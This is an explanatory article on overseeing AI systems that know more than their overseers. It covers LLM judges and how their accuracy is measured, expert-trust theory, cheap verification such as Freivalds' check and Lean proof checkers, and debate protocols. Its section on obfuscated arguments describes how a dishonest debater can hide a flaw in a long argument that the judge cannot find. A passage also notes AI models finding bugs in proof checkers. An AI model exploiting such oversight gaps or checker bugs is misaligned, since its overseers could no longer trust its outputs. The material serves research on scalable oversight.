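# When the overseer knows less of the subject than the system it oversees

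## What an overseer needs to know and how its accuracy is measured

Overseeing an AI system means checking its output and acting on the result, by approving an answer, scoring it, sending it back, or stopping the system. The overseer may be a person or another AI model. An overseer that gives a verdict or score on a particular output is called a judge, and a large language model (LLM, the kind of model behind chatbots) prompted to do this is an LLM judge. Unlike a teacher marking schoolwork, an overseer often knows less about the subject than the system it checks. The difference between what the two know about the subject is called the knowledge gap.

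### Where overseers work

One use of oversight is in training, where developers ask people or models which of a system's answers are better and use their verdicts to change the system. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the government body that tests advanced models, assumes that the model has more expertise than the people rating it. A mistaken verdict is harmful here because the system can learn the mistake.

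Overseers also grade tests, deciding which of a model's answers count as right. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) found in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* that LLM judges do this grading, supply feedback for training, annotate data and screen live conversations for harmful content. According to the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), deployed systems that carry out long tasks now typically have one advanced AI agent monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning.

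The last overseer is the user, who must decide, often alone, whether to accept the system's answer. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans went back through the transcripts of a 2025 laboratory study and found that models had frequently given incorrect advice to novices, who have little to check it against.

### Three different deficits

A judge may not know the facts of the field, and even a physicist may not be competent to judge all of physics. To check several physics tests for *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited faculty and graduate researchers and matched each problem to someone from its subfield. They still checked only 56 of the 70 challenges in CritPt, a set of research-level questions, partly because they could not find experts in the remaining subfields.

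A judge may also be unable to follow the reasoning, even when they can see everything. The AI Security Institute gives the example of a model that writes code for human raters who cannot tell from reading it whether or how it will run.

The judge may also not have seen the source the answer relies on. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a user who asked how much it usually costs to build a second floor onto a house. The system found three passages and replied that they did not settle the question. An LLM judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three runs. When the same judge also saw the passages, it flagged the reply because one passage gave a cost of $100 to $300 per square foot.

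A more capable judge does not make up for the missing passages. Kumar and colleagues tested judges on the annotated answers from which this example comes, using a score that combines how many real errors a judge finds with how many of its complaints are justified. The most capable judge scored 0.217 without the source, while a mid-tier judge scored 0.336 with it. They argue that even a very capable judge cannot recover a distinction from the answer alone if the answer does not contain it. The judge's own knowledge of the world helps a little, but unreliably.

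Experiments often mix these deficits. In many studies of debate, where two models argue opposing answers before a judge, the debaters have read a text that the judge has not. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) relays an objection that Kenton and colleagues raised in 2024, that the gap between people and very capable systems will probably extend across reasoning, creativity and factual knowledge, and hiding a text imitates only a small part of it. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) also points out that a judge working alone has less information than a judge who hears the debate. If the second judge does better, it may simply be because the debate revealed some of the hidden text. The same question applies to sandwiching, in which non-experts oversee a more capable model and experts check the result. Success with hidden texts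 may not carry over to a judge who lacks training, because training takes years and an experimenter can supply a missing document in seconds.

### How common the gap already is

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares models with PhD holders and equivalent professionals on two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each. The questions cover experiment design, laboratory technique and general knowledge of the field. The experts scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Models scored well below the biology experts in 2022 and passed them in early 2024. By late 2025, the best models scored up to 60% higher than the experts, which in biology means a score of roughly 61%. On a subset about troubleshooting failed experiments, the experts scored 44% in biology and 38% in chemistry, and the best models scored almost 90% higher.

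These figures compare how well people and models answer questions, but a chemist who could not have produced an answer may still recognise a bad one. The figures are also partly circular, because LLM judges graded the troubleshooting answers, and the AI Security Institute says it is still working on how to validate such graders. Still, the direction of the difference is hard to doubt, and the models have improved since. It took a team of specialists to check the CritPt challenges, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol averaged 87.5% on the 54 that Ansari and colleagues kept after their review.

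### Measuring a judge

Measuring a judge's accuracy requires ground truth, meaning the correct verdict on each answer, determined independently of that judge. Ground truth can come from an exam's answer key, a panel of experts, or running a program. The simplest measure is agreement, the share of items on which two judges give the same verdict. When a judge's verdicts are compared with the ground truth instead of another judge's, agreement equals accuracy.

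A judge's rate of agreement with the ground truth is misleading when most answers are right. If 80 of 100 answers are right and the judge approves all 100, it agrees with the ground truth 80% of the time but catches none of the 20 errors.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by asking how much agreement chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the two judges gave their verdicts independently, each at its usual rate. The judge in the example always approves and the ground-truth verdict is "right" 80% of the time, so $p_e = 1 \times 0.8 + 0 \times 0.2 = 0.8$. Observed agreement is also 0.8, so kappa is 0, whereas a perfect judge would get 1.

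False acceptance means approving an answer that is wrong. Its rate is the share of wrong answers that the judge approves, here 20 out of 20. (The share of approved answers that are wrong is a different number, 20 out of 100.)

Macro-F1 is the average of two scores, one for right answers and one for wrong answers. Each score is $2TP/(2TP + FP + FN)$, where $TP$ is the number of items the judge correctly put in the class, $FP$ the number it put there by mistake, and $FN$ the number it missed. Balanced accuracy is a simpler measure that averages the share of right answers the judge approved and the share of wrong answers it rejected. A judge that guesses scores 0.5.

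The table compares the approve-everything judge with a hypothetical second judge, which approves 68 of the 80 right answers and rejects 12 of the 20 wrong ones.

| Measure | Approves everything | Second judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with ground truth | 80% | 80% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.42 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.44 | 0.71 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| False acceptance | 100% | 40% |

Real judges can come close to the middle column. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 LLMs judge feedback that models had written on 366 faulty student programs, and compared the verdicts with those of human experts. Most of the judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but typically caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so overall accuracy barely reflected these misses. A judge with exactly those rates would be right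 about 91% of the time, while one that approved everything would be right about 92.5% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but accepted the smallest share of the valid feedback. The study tested models from 2025 or earlier on one kind of task.

Such leniency also makes the systems under test look more alike. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) show in *Balanced Accuracy* that the measured difference between two models is the true difference times a constant factor, which is the share of right answers the judge approves minus the share of wrong answers it approves. For a judge that approves 96% of right answers and 75% of wrong ones, the factor is 0.21. If one model is right 90% of the time and another 80%, their measured accuracies will be about 94% and 92%.

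Correcting for chance agreement can substantially lower a judge's score. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran 21 LLM judges on JudgeBench, a test in which one of two answers is objectively correct. Llama 3.3 70B agreed with the labels on 66.4% of items, but its kappa, which corrects for chance, was 0.283. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 95.6% agreement and a kappa of 0.875. Across all 21 judges, agreement averaged 23.7 points higher than kappa.

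Kappa can be misleadingly low when nearly every item belongs to one class. If two careful judges put the same 49 of 50 items in one class and disagree on the last, kappa is zero. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) leaves kappa out for this reason, because its test sets are deliberately lopsided. Collot and colleagues object more broadly that correcting for chance is unnecessary when the truth is known, and they recommend balanced accuracy.

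Macro-F1 also changes with the mix of items. In one of their cases, 8.3% of 1,000 outputs broke a rule. One judge caught 76% of the violations and another caught 57%, but the second raised fewer false alarms and so scored higher on both accuracy (0.90 against 0.85) and macro-F1 (0.71 against 0.68). The first judge had the higher balanced accuracy, 0.81 against 0.75. For anyone worried about errors getting through, the relevant measure is the false acceptance rate, the share of violations a judge misses, which was 24% for the first judge and 43% for the second.

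All these measures require a verdict on every item. A judge abstains when it declines to give one because it lacks the knowledge. Abstaining can be the right response to a knowledge gap, but a judge that abstains on every hard case will score very well on the rest, so its accuracy on the answered items means little without the share left unanswered. The reason the judge is unsure also matters. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) separates the judge's own ignorance from real disagreement among experts, because more expert labels reduce only the ignorance. In Lail's tests, the judge's stated confidence did not predict its actual error.

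### Why agreement with experts is not accuracy

In most specialist subjects, no program can check the answer, so the ground truth is whatever experts decided. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes a procedure in which trained raters apply a written standard and a senior expert resolves their disagreements. Cases that remain unresolved go to a larger group, which takes a majority vote if it cannot agree. The procedure is sensible, but the ground truth for items decided by vote is the majority's opinion. Physicians also disagree with one another about the same answers. Experts can disagree without anyone being mistaken, because some items have more than one correct rating. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) deals with such items, where scoring against a single official label penalises a judge for choosing another defensible rating.

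Experts also get things wrong. Humanity's Last Exam is a test built from questions that specialists contributed. Ansari and colleagues examined the 98 physics questions on which the grader had rejected every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol. In 86 of them, the question or its reference answer (the answer used for grading) was faulty. The grader had rejected a correct answer in 4, and the model had made a mistake in only 8. These questions were selected because the model appeared to fail them, so the proportions do not describe the whole exam. Still, the model's average score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the auditors removed the faulty questions and regraded the rest. Some of the faults were easy to overlook. For example, one CritPt problem asked for an energy without stating a convention, and the two natural readings gave results that differed by a factor of four.

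An LLM judge that agreed perfectly with the original answer key would have reproduced the key's mistakes. As systems overtake the people who write the keys, disagreements between judge and expert become harder to interpret, because either may be wrong. Even when they agree, they can share a misconception. A consistent judge can also be inaccurate. Qwen 3 8B gave almost identical verdicts each time Norman and colleagues repeated a test, yet its kappa on JudgeBench was 0.289. Where expert opinion is the best standard available, it is useful to compare how often the judge agrees with the experts to how often the experts agree with each other.

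### Kinds of evidence

- Theory shows what a judge could or could not achieve under stated assumptions. It cannot show how often real judges fail.
- Tests with known answers measure accuracy and false acceptance directly, but only on questions that somebody has been able to settle.
- Comparisons with clinicians, lawyers and chemists come closer to real professional work. What they usually measure is agreement with experts.
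- Studies of people without expertise show which errors such raters miss. The results need not hold for LLM judges.
- Sandwiching and debate experiments test whether a weaker overseer can get useful help from a stronger model. Much depends on whether the gap is one of knowledge or only of access to a text.
- Trials of remedies run the same judge with and without a source, a reference answer or an expert's help, and so measure what the addition is worth on that task.

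## What theory says about judging work you do not understand

A judge who cannot assess an answer on its merits must rely on evidence about whoever gave it. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman examined the human version of this problem. A layperson must decide which of two supposed experts to believe when they contradict each other, but lacks the time or ability to learn the field and has no opinions about it worth trusting. The philosopher John Hardwig had called such reliance on experts blind. Goldman disagreed, because a layperson who lacks an expert's reasons for a conclusion can still have reasons to think that the expert's reasons are good.

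### Goldman's five sources of evidence

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence the novice could use: the arguments the experts give, agreement from other experts, appraisals by third parties (including credentials), signs of self-interest or bias, and the experts' track records.

Philosophers dispute whether any of this carries over to AI. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) denies that AI systems can have genuine expertise. Majszak and Sartori's *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority* (2026), replying to a different critic, defends comparing AI to experts, arguing that the comparison only requires AI to be a possible source of authority and trust. Either way, an overseer still faces the practical problem that *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (2026) describes as deciding which AI "pseudoexperts" to rely on.

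Experts' arguments are of limited use to a novice even when the experts are human. Most of an expert's premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that the novice cannot tell whether they are true. The novice can still watch how the experts answer each other. If one rebuts every point and the other rebuts none, the first probably knows more. Goldman also gives a little weight to quick, smooth replies, but warns that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses reply this way too. Language models are fluent whether or not they are right. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), which applies ideas from personnel security to AI, points out that the models' eloquence and confident tone lead people to overestimate their competence. Rebuttals are still somewhat informative if someone can raise the right objections.

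Agreement among experts counts only as far as they are independent. Let $H$ be the claim in dispute, and let $X$ and $Y$ stand for two experts' each believing it. The strength of their joint evidence is

$$\frac{P(X, Y \mid H)}{P(X, Y \mid \text{not } H)} = \frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \text{not } H)}$$

A second expert's opinion adds nothing if that expert is just as likely to follow the first when the claim is false as when it is true. Suppose a claim starts at even odds and each expert is right 80% of the time. One endorsement raises its probability to 80%, and a second, independent one raises it to 94%. If the second expert copies the first, it stays at 80%. Coady objects in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions does not hold in general and that the formal argument for it rests on an illegitimate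 assumption, but agrees that going by the number of experts on each side is often a bad idea.

It is doubtful that AI models judge independently of one another. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) cites earlier findings that real classifiers (programs that sort items into categories) are highly similar, and that a better classifier is mostly right wherever a worse one is. Agreement among three chatbots may therefore be little better as evidence than the answer of one.

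Credentials rest on the judgement of people who know the field. A model's nearest equivalent is its exam results, which are only as good as the answer key. A novice that is itself a language model may also give credentials too much weight. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) tested this by telling models that someone had endorsed a particular answer and varying that person's rank, for example from medical student to board-certified physician. The rank was only a label in the prompt, which anyone could have written. Correct endorsements raised accuracy more as the endorser's rank rose, and models that reason at length were about as susceptible as the others.

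Goldman illustrates bias with a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports with nonprofit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company funding. A novice can often find out who funded a report, but a bias that a whole field shares is harder to detect, because other experts' testimony is no check on it. AI models are in a similar position, because developers commonly train them on raters' approval, which favours answers that raters like. Comparing rival models will not reveal a slant they all acquired this way.

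Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the novice's best evidence. Using it need not be circular, even if the novice could not have judged the expert's past answers when they were given, because a question that only experts can answer at one time can become easy later. In 2000, only an astronomer could say whether Santa Fe would see a solar eclipse on April 22, 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to tell. Likewise, a car owner who doesn't know what is wrong with the engine can see whether the mechanic's repair worked.

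Track records remain most useful as evidence when the expert is an AI model, because a developer can ask it thousands of questions and count the successes. However, the record covers only questions that somebody can eventually settle, and a new version of the model starts without one. Goldman allows novices to extend some trust from a proven expert to the people that expert trained. It is less clear that they should extend it to a model's successor, since retraining can change the model's behaviour in unintended ways.

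### When checking is easier than producing

The car owner needs far less knowledge to recognise a successful repair than to carry one out. Much of the hope that a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger system depends on finding other work that takes far less knowledge to judge than to do.

Checking a matrix product is a clear example from mathematics. Suppose a system multiplies two matrices (tables of numbers) $A$ and $B$, each with $n$ rows and columns, and reports the result as $C$. Repeating the calculation in the ordinary way takes about $n^3$ multiplications. In Freivalds' check, the overseer picks a random list $r$ of $n$ zeros and ones and compares $A(Br)$ with $Cr$, which takes about $3n^2$. The overseer doesn't need to know which entry of $C$ is wrong. A wrong $C$ fails the comparison at least half the time, so the chance that it passes ten comparisons, each with a new random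 list, is below one in a thousand.

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, ask when checks like this would justify a person in accepting a model's claim. In their setup, the person requests details one at a time, each passed check adds evidence, and the person accepts the claim once the evidence crosses a threshold fixed in advance. A check counts as evidence only if it has a known minimum chance of exposing a false claim, however cleverly the model responds. Asking the model to explain itself does not qualify, since an explanation can be plausible without being true. They prove that, with checks that meet this condition, the probability of ever accepting a false claim stays below a limit the person can choose.

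One of their examples is a conference schedule that must meet 100 requirements. Suppose the organiser checks one at random each time. If the schedule violates ten of them, 29 checks will find a violation with 95% probability. If it violates only one, reaching the same probability takes 299 random checks, so it would be quicker to go through the whole list. Spot checks save work when an error shows up in many places. Freivalds' method spreads errors out artificially, so that a single wrong entry in $C$ affects the comparison for at least half of all possible lists.

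People also make mistakes while checking. Zhang and colleagues show that the probability of accepting a true claim is at least the probability that, in every round, the model answers adequately and the person checks correctly. If both happen 98% of the time in each round, the guaranteed probability is 82% for ten rounds and only 36% for fifty. Splitting a review into smaller checks therefore helps only if each check becomes much easier. The larger obstacle is that the guarantees depend on error rates that must come from the task. These rates can be determined for a schedule, but for a legal opinion nobody knows the chance that a given question would expose a mistake. In simulations where one LLM questioned another on difficult science questions, the answers accepted without revision were more accurate for some pairs of models but not for others.

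The asymmetry between doing and checking disappears when checking a task means doing it again. Without seeing how the patient fares, a judge can tell whether a yes-or-no diagnosis is right only by making the diagnosis independently. Checking is also unreliable when failure is easy to mistake for success. An owner who checks a car only by listening to the engine start won't notice that the brakes are leaking.

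### Proofs that a machine can check

An overseer needs the least knowledge where a program can check every step. Mathematical proofs written in the programming language Lean can be checked this way. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines long, and reading it at one line per second would take more than six months without a break. The day after its release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

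The certification rests on four findings: the formal statement of the hypothesis is right, the code compiles, the theorem it proves is exactly that statement, and several independent proof checkers accept the proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors and that one independently written checker checked the full proof in about 28 minutes. None of this required anyone to follow the argument, and the communities still look forward to the work that will explain its new ideas.

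People have to trust the checker instead. In Lean, a proof counts only if a small program, the kernel, accepts it. As Breitner recounts in *Riemann con leche* (2026), AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, and for a short time they found several in the kernel and in other checkers. One precaution is to run several checkers written by different people, which are unlikely to share a bug. A stronger one is to prove the checker correct. Two of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof, one of them Breitner's, come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory. Breitner had not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being explicitly asked to.

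About 45% of OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts of October 2026 came with some Lean code for this kind of check, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error, and none of those three had any Lean code. A reader can easily overlook a sign error, but a proof checker would probably catch it. The three withdrawals don't measure the error rate, though, because nobody has yet examined all the papers.

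A person must still judge whether the formal statement expresses the intended claim. Xena gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ and $n$ with $n \ge 3$, $a^n + b^n \ne c^n$. In Lean the natural numbers include zero, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$, so the statement is false. People would notice this error when no proof compiled. An error that makes the statement too weak is more dangerous, because the checker will accept a proof of it.

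Lean code can also prove less than a reader assumes. Of 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, Xena counts around 38 whose code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered everything, so anyone who took "checked in Lean" as approval of the whole paper would be responsible for the mistake.

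For the Riemann hypothesis this was a small problem, since Lean's main library, Mathlib, already had a statement that experts had vetted. Other theorems are harder to state. The company Axiom announced a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the theorem that lists the building blocks of finite symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the Xena post reports that its author had not yet met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the so-called sporadic groups. The overseer needs to understand only the statement, not the proof, but for some theorems even that takes considerable expertise. Most professional questions, such as whether a patient needs surgery, have no formal statement.

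### Obfuscated arguments

Without a machine to check each step, everyone may miss a flaw in a long argument. Debate is meant to help. A judge who could not find the mistake in an answer may recognise it once a second model points it out, and the debaters can keep narrowing the dispute until they reach a claim small enough for the judge to settle. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, explain that debate can fail when an argument is obfuscated, meaning that it contains a flaw neither debater can find with any feasible amount of computation.

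A dishonest debater may present an argument with a thousand steps, one of which is wrong. Its honest opponent may have good grounds for thinking the conclusion false but be unable to find the wrong step. In the usual form of debate, the opponent then loses the point. Nobody can find a flaw in the honest debater's own argument either, so the judge is left with two unrefuted arguments and the debate ends in a draw. A judge who distrusted every long argument would reject honest ones too.

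Buhl and colleagues hope that a different format, prover-estimator debate, will work better. One model breaks its argument into smaller claims and the other assigns each a probability, which lets the second model express doubt without locating the error. This requires that the conclusion not be too sensitive to those probabilities. In the thousand-step argument, if the steps are independent, a probability of 99.99% for each makes the conclusion about 90% likely, while 99.9% makes it 37% likely. Few estimators could tell 99.99% from 99.9%. Where the requirement fails, the protocol gives no answer, which is safe but unhelpful if it happens often. The protocol also assumes that human judgements reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions that do reach a person. Buhl and colleagues do not think a strong safety argument of this kind is possible yet.

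### A toy model of the knowledge gap

A simple calculation shows how missing knowledge affects a judge's measured performance over many answers. Suppose 80% of a system's answers are right, and the judge knows enough to give the correct verdict on a share $k$ of all answers. It cannot tell right from wrong on the rest, and approves 80% of them regardless of whether they are right.

On the items it does not know, the judge agrees with the ground truth whenever it approves a right answer or happens to reject a wrong one, which is $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$ of the time. Therefore

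$$\text{agreement} = k + 0.68(1-k), \qquad \text{false acceptance} = 0.8(1-k)$$

| Share the judge knows ($k$) | Agreement | Cohen's kappa | Wrong answers approved | Approved answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 87% | 0.6 | 32% | 8% |
| 0.2 | 74% | 0.2 | 64% | 16% |
| 0 | 68% | 0 | 80% | 20% |

When $k$ falls from 0.6 to 0.2, the judge loses two thirds of its knowledge and the share of wrong answers it approves doubles, but agreement drops only 13 points, from 87% to 74%. Kappa equals $k$ exactly in this model, because the share of answers the judge approves equals the share that are right.

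The model assumes that the system's mistakes are spread evenly over what the judge knows and does not know, which favours the judge. But the judge and the system may well struggle with the same hard items. In the worst case for $k = 0.6$, every wrong answer falls among the items the judge does not know. Agreement is then 80% and the judge approves 80% of the errors, although it knows as much as before. The judge could avoid all of these false acceptances by passing unfamiliar items to an expert, but only if it recognised them as unfamiliar.

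### Why a weaker judge saves few expert labels

A developer who wants to know a new model's accuracy might have an LLM judge grade a hundred thousand answers and experts grade a few hundred, then use the expert grades to measure and correct for the judge's mistakes. Dorner and colleagues prove that when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, even the best correction can at most halve the number of expert labels needed, however many answers the judge grades.

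The standard correction takes the judge's average verdict over the large set. On the small set, it measures how far the experts' labels differ from the judge's verdicts on average, and then adds this difference to the first figure. The result is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average, but it fluctuates with the choice of items that the experts happened to label. The more closely the verdicts track the labels, the less it fluctuates. With the best weighting of the two sources, the judge's help is equivalent to multiplying the number of expert labels by at most

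$$\tau = \frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between verdict and ground truth across items. Dorner and colleagues show that no other unbiased method can do better, using the Cramér-Rao bound, a general limit on how precise an estimate from given data can be.

The remaining step is to show that $\rho^2$ cannot exceed one half when the judge's agreement with the ground truth is at least 50% and no higher than the model's accuracy. The model's accuracy, the share of right answers the judge approves, and the share of wrong answers it rejects together determine the correlation. The proof maximises $\rho^2$ over all permitted combinations of these three numbers. $\rho^2$ is highest when the judge rejects every wrong answer and both judge and model are close to perfect.

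Suppose the model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right and the judge also makes 100 mistakes. If the judge catches all 100 wrong answers, its mistakes must all be rejections of correct answers, so it rejects 200 answers and half of those rejections are unjustified. Here $\rho^2$ is 0.44, and 1,000 expert labels plus the judge are worth 1,800 expert labels alone. As the model and the judge become more accurate, this factor of 1.8 approaches 2 but never exceeds it.

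Most judges fall well short of that best case. In the toy model, $\rho$ also equals $k$. The judge that knows a fifth of the items agrees with the ground truth 74% of the time, less than the system's 80% accuracy, so the theorem applies. With this judge, 960 expert labels are as useful as 1,000 without it. The judge that knows 60% of the items is more accurate than the system, so the theorem does not cover it, but it only reduces the number of labels needed from 1,000 to 640.

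Using a judge's verdicts without correction can rank a worse model above a better one. Suppose a judge grades models on 100 two-option questions by comparing their answers with its own, and 70 of its own answers are right. Model A is right on those 70 and ten more, and model B on those 70 and twenty more. Model A matches the judge on 90 questions, including the 20 that both get wrong, while model B matches it on 80, so the better model gets the lower score. Real models' correct answers do not overlap this neatly, but when Dorner and colleagues used Llama 3 70B, which scored 79% on the general-knowledge test MMLU, to grade the ten leading models of July 2024, the resulting ranking was badly out of order.

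They also calculated the possible savings from real results. On MMLU, the factor stayed below two except when strong models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker one. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 stood in for experts who compared chatbot answers, it was also below two, and often substantially lower. Letting the judge express its confidence as a probability helped somewhat but did not lift the limit for stronger models. These models are all old now, but the theorem does not depend on their age.

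The limit assumes that the developer samples questions at random, wants an unbiased estimate, and treats judge and model as black boxes. Cleverer sampling might save a little more. Comparing judge and model also assumes that judging an answer is about as hard as giving one. Where checking is much easier, a judge that knows less than the model can still be more accurate, and the limit loosens in proportion: a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could multiply the labels by up to four. The same mathematics applies to people. If a group of non-experts is less accurate than the model, their majority vote saves no more expert work than an LLM judge of the same accuracy.

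The theorem concerns a model's average accuracy. A judge too weak to replace experts in measuring that average may still catch some individual errors before they reach a user.

### Oversight as a contest

Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, ask how the chance of successful oversight changes as the gap between overseer and system widens. They model oversight as a game and give each side a rating like those used in chess. The difference between two chess players' ratings predicts how they will score against each other, and a player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to win about 9% of the available points. In the oversight game, a side's rating rises with its general capability only within a certain range. Below that range the player is too weak to take part meaningfully, and above it more capability brings no further advantage in that game.

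Oversight therefore does not necessarily get worse at a steady rate as the capability gap widens. The overseer's success rate may hardly change on an easy task, where both sides are close to the maximum score, and then fall quickly on a harder one. The ratings are specific to a game, so an overseer's success in catching bad code does not predict its success in medicine. General capability is also a rough measure of subject knowledge, since a very capable overseer may never have learned the one fact that an answer gets wrong.

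## LLM judges on questions they cannot answer themselves

Researchers can find out whether a judge knows the answer to a question by asking it the question. They can then have the judge grade other answers to the same question that experts have already marked right or wrong, and compare its grading accuracy on questions it can and cannot answer itself.

### Finance questions with expert answers

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, ran this comparison on BFF-Bench, a set of 160 business and finance questions that professionals wrote from scratch. Each question and its reference answer took about an hour to write and check. One question concerns a two-year lease on telephones that begins on April 1, 2023, with $3,000 due at once and $9,000 due at the end of each year of the lease. The international accounting standard lets a company spread the cost of such small leases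 evenly, so the correct expense for 2023 is nine months at $10,500 a year, or $7,875. A judge that has not learned this rule could easily accept an answer that records the $3,000 paid that year.

The team added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an older test of chatbots. GPT-4 had written the reference answers for these, and the team corrected the 15 that had a wrong result or invalid reasoning. Six models then answered all 200 questions, giving 1,200 answers. Three annotators marked each answer correct, incorrect or "not sure". For the finance questions, the annotators were the professionals who had written the questions. The annotators could see the reference answer and marked an answer incorrect if any part of it was wrong. The team left out the 14% of cases in which the annotators reached no clear verdict.

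Five of the six models also served as judges. Each judge graded the answers with no reference, with its own answer as the reference, and with the expert's answer as the reference. The table gives each judge's agreement with the experts' verdicts, measured by Cohen's kappa, when it graded one answer at a time.

| Judge | Did it answer the question correctly itself? | No reference | Its own answer | Expert's answer |
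|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| | No | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| | No | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi 4 | Yes | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| | No | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Yes | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| | No | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | Yes | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| | No | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

Without a reference, every judge agreed less with the experts on questions it had got wrong. The drop was large for every judge except Yi, the weakest. Phi 4 did hardly better than chance on those questions.

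The drop also appears in a second test, where the judge chose between one right and one wrong answer. GPT-4o's kappa in that test was 0.78 on questions it could answer and 0.30 on the others. Kappa shifts with the mix of right and wrong answers, but the mix was fixed here, so this effect could explain only some of the drop in the first test. GPT-4o's kappa on the questions it couldn't answer rose to 0.83 once it had the expert's answer, so the low score came mainly from lacking the answer, not from those questions being harder for anyone to grade.

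Letting a judge write its own reference answer does not help on questions it cannot answer. In the two-answer test, doing so lowered GPT-4o's kappa on those questions from 0.30 to 0.16, presumably because GPT-4o was then comparing both answers with a wrong one. The judges were also more likely, on average, to approve a wrong answer if they had written it themselves.

A weak judge with a good reference can beat a strong judge without one. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model that got fewer than half of the finance questions right, judged better with the experts' answers than GPT-4o did unaided. Whether the reference is correct matters more than where it came from. On the questions GPT-4o had answered correctly, the five judges together reached a kappa of 0.69 with the expert's answer and 0.61 with GPT-4o's. They reached 0.46 with no reference and only 0.21 with an expert's answer edited to be wrong,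 so a wrong reference can be worse than none. Judges occasionally noticed that the reference was wrong and overruled it, but most of the right answers that judges accepted despite a wrong reference were accepted through muddled reasoning.

All of these models date from 2024 or earlier. Current models would answer many more of the questions, so fewer would fall in the "No" rows. Nothing in the experiment suggests that a newer judge would do well on the questions it still could not answer.

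### Choosing between a right and a wrong answer

*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024), the test that Norman and colleagues used, addresses the same problem without experts. Tan and colleagues took questions from difficult exams, puzzles and coding contests that a program can mark. They had GPT-4o answer each question several times and kept only those it sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. From these they built 350 pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer. Because the same model wrote both, the judge gets little help from differences in style.

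The judge sees every pair twice, once in each order, and gets no credit if its choice changes. Tan and colleagues treat 50% as the score for guessing, but a judge that tossed a coin separately for each order would score 25%. A judge that recognises some right answers but is swayed by the order on many of the other pairs can therefore score near 50%.

GPT-4o scored 51% with a simple prompt and 57% when prompted to work out its own answer first. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64%. The highest score was 81%, reached in early 2025 by o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. Claude Opus 4.6 has since reached 95.6% in tests by Norman and colleagues, though their set-up differed.

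The scores by subject are still informative:

| Judge | Knowledge | Reasoning | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51% | 54% | 75% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59% | 83% | 80% | 93% |
| o3-mini (high effort) | 68% | 90% | 88% | 100% |

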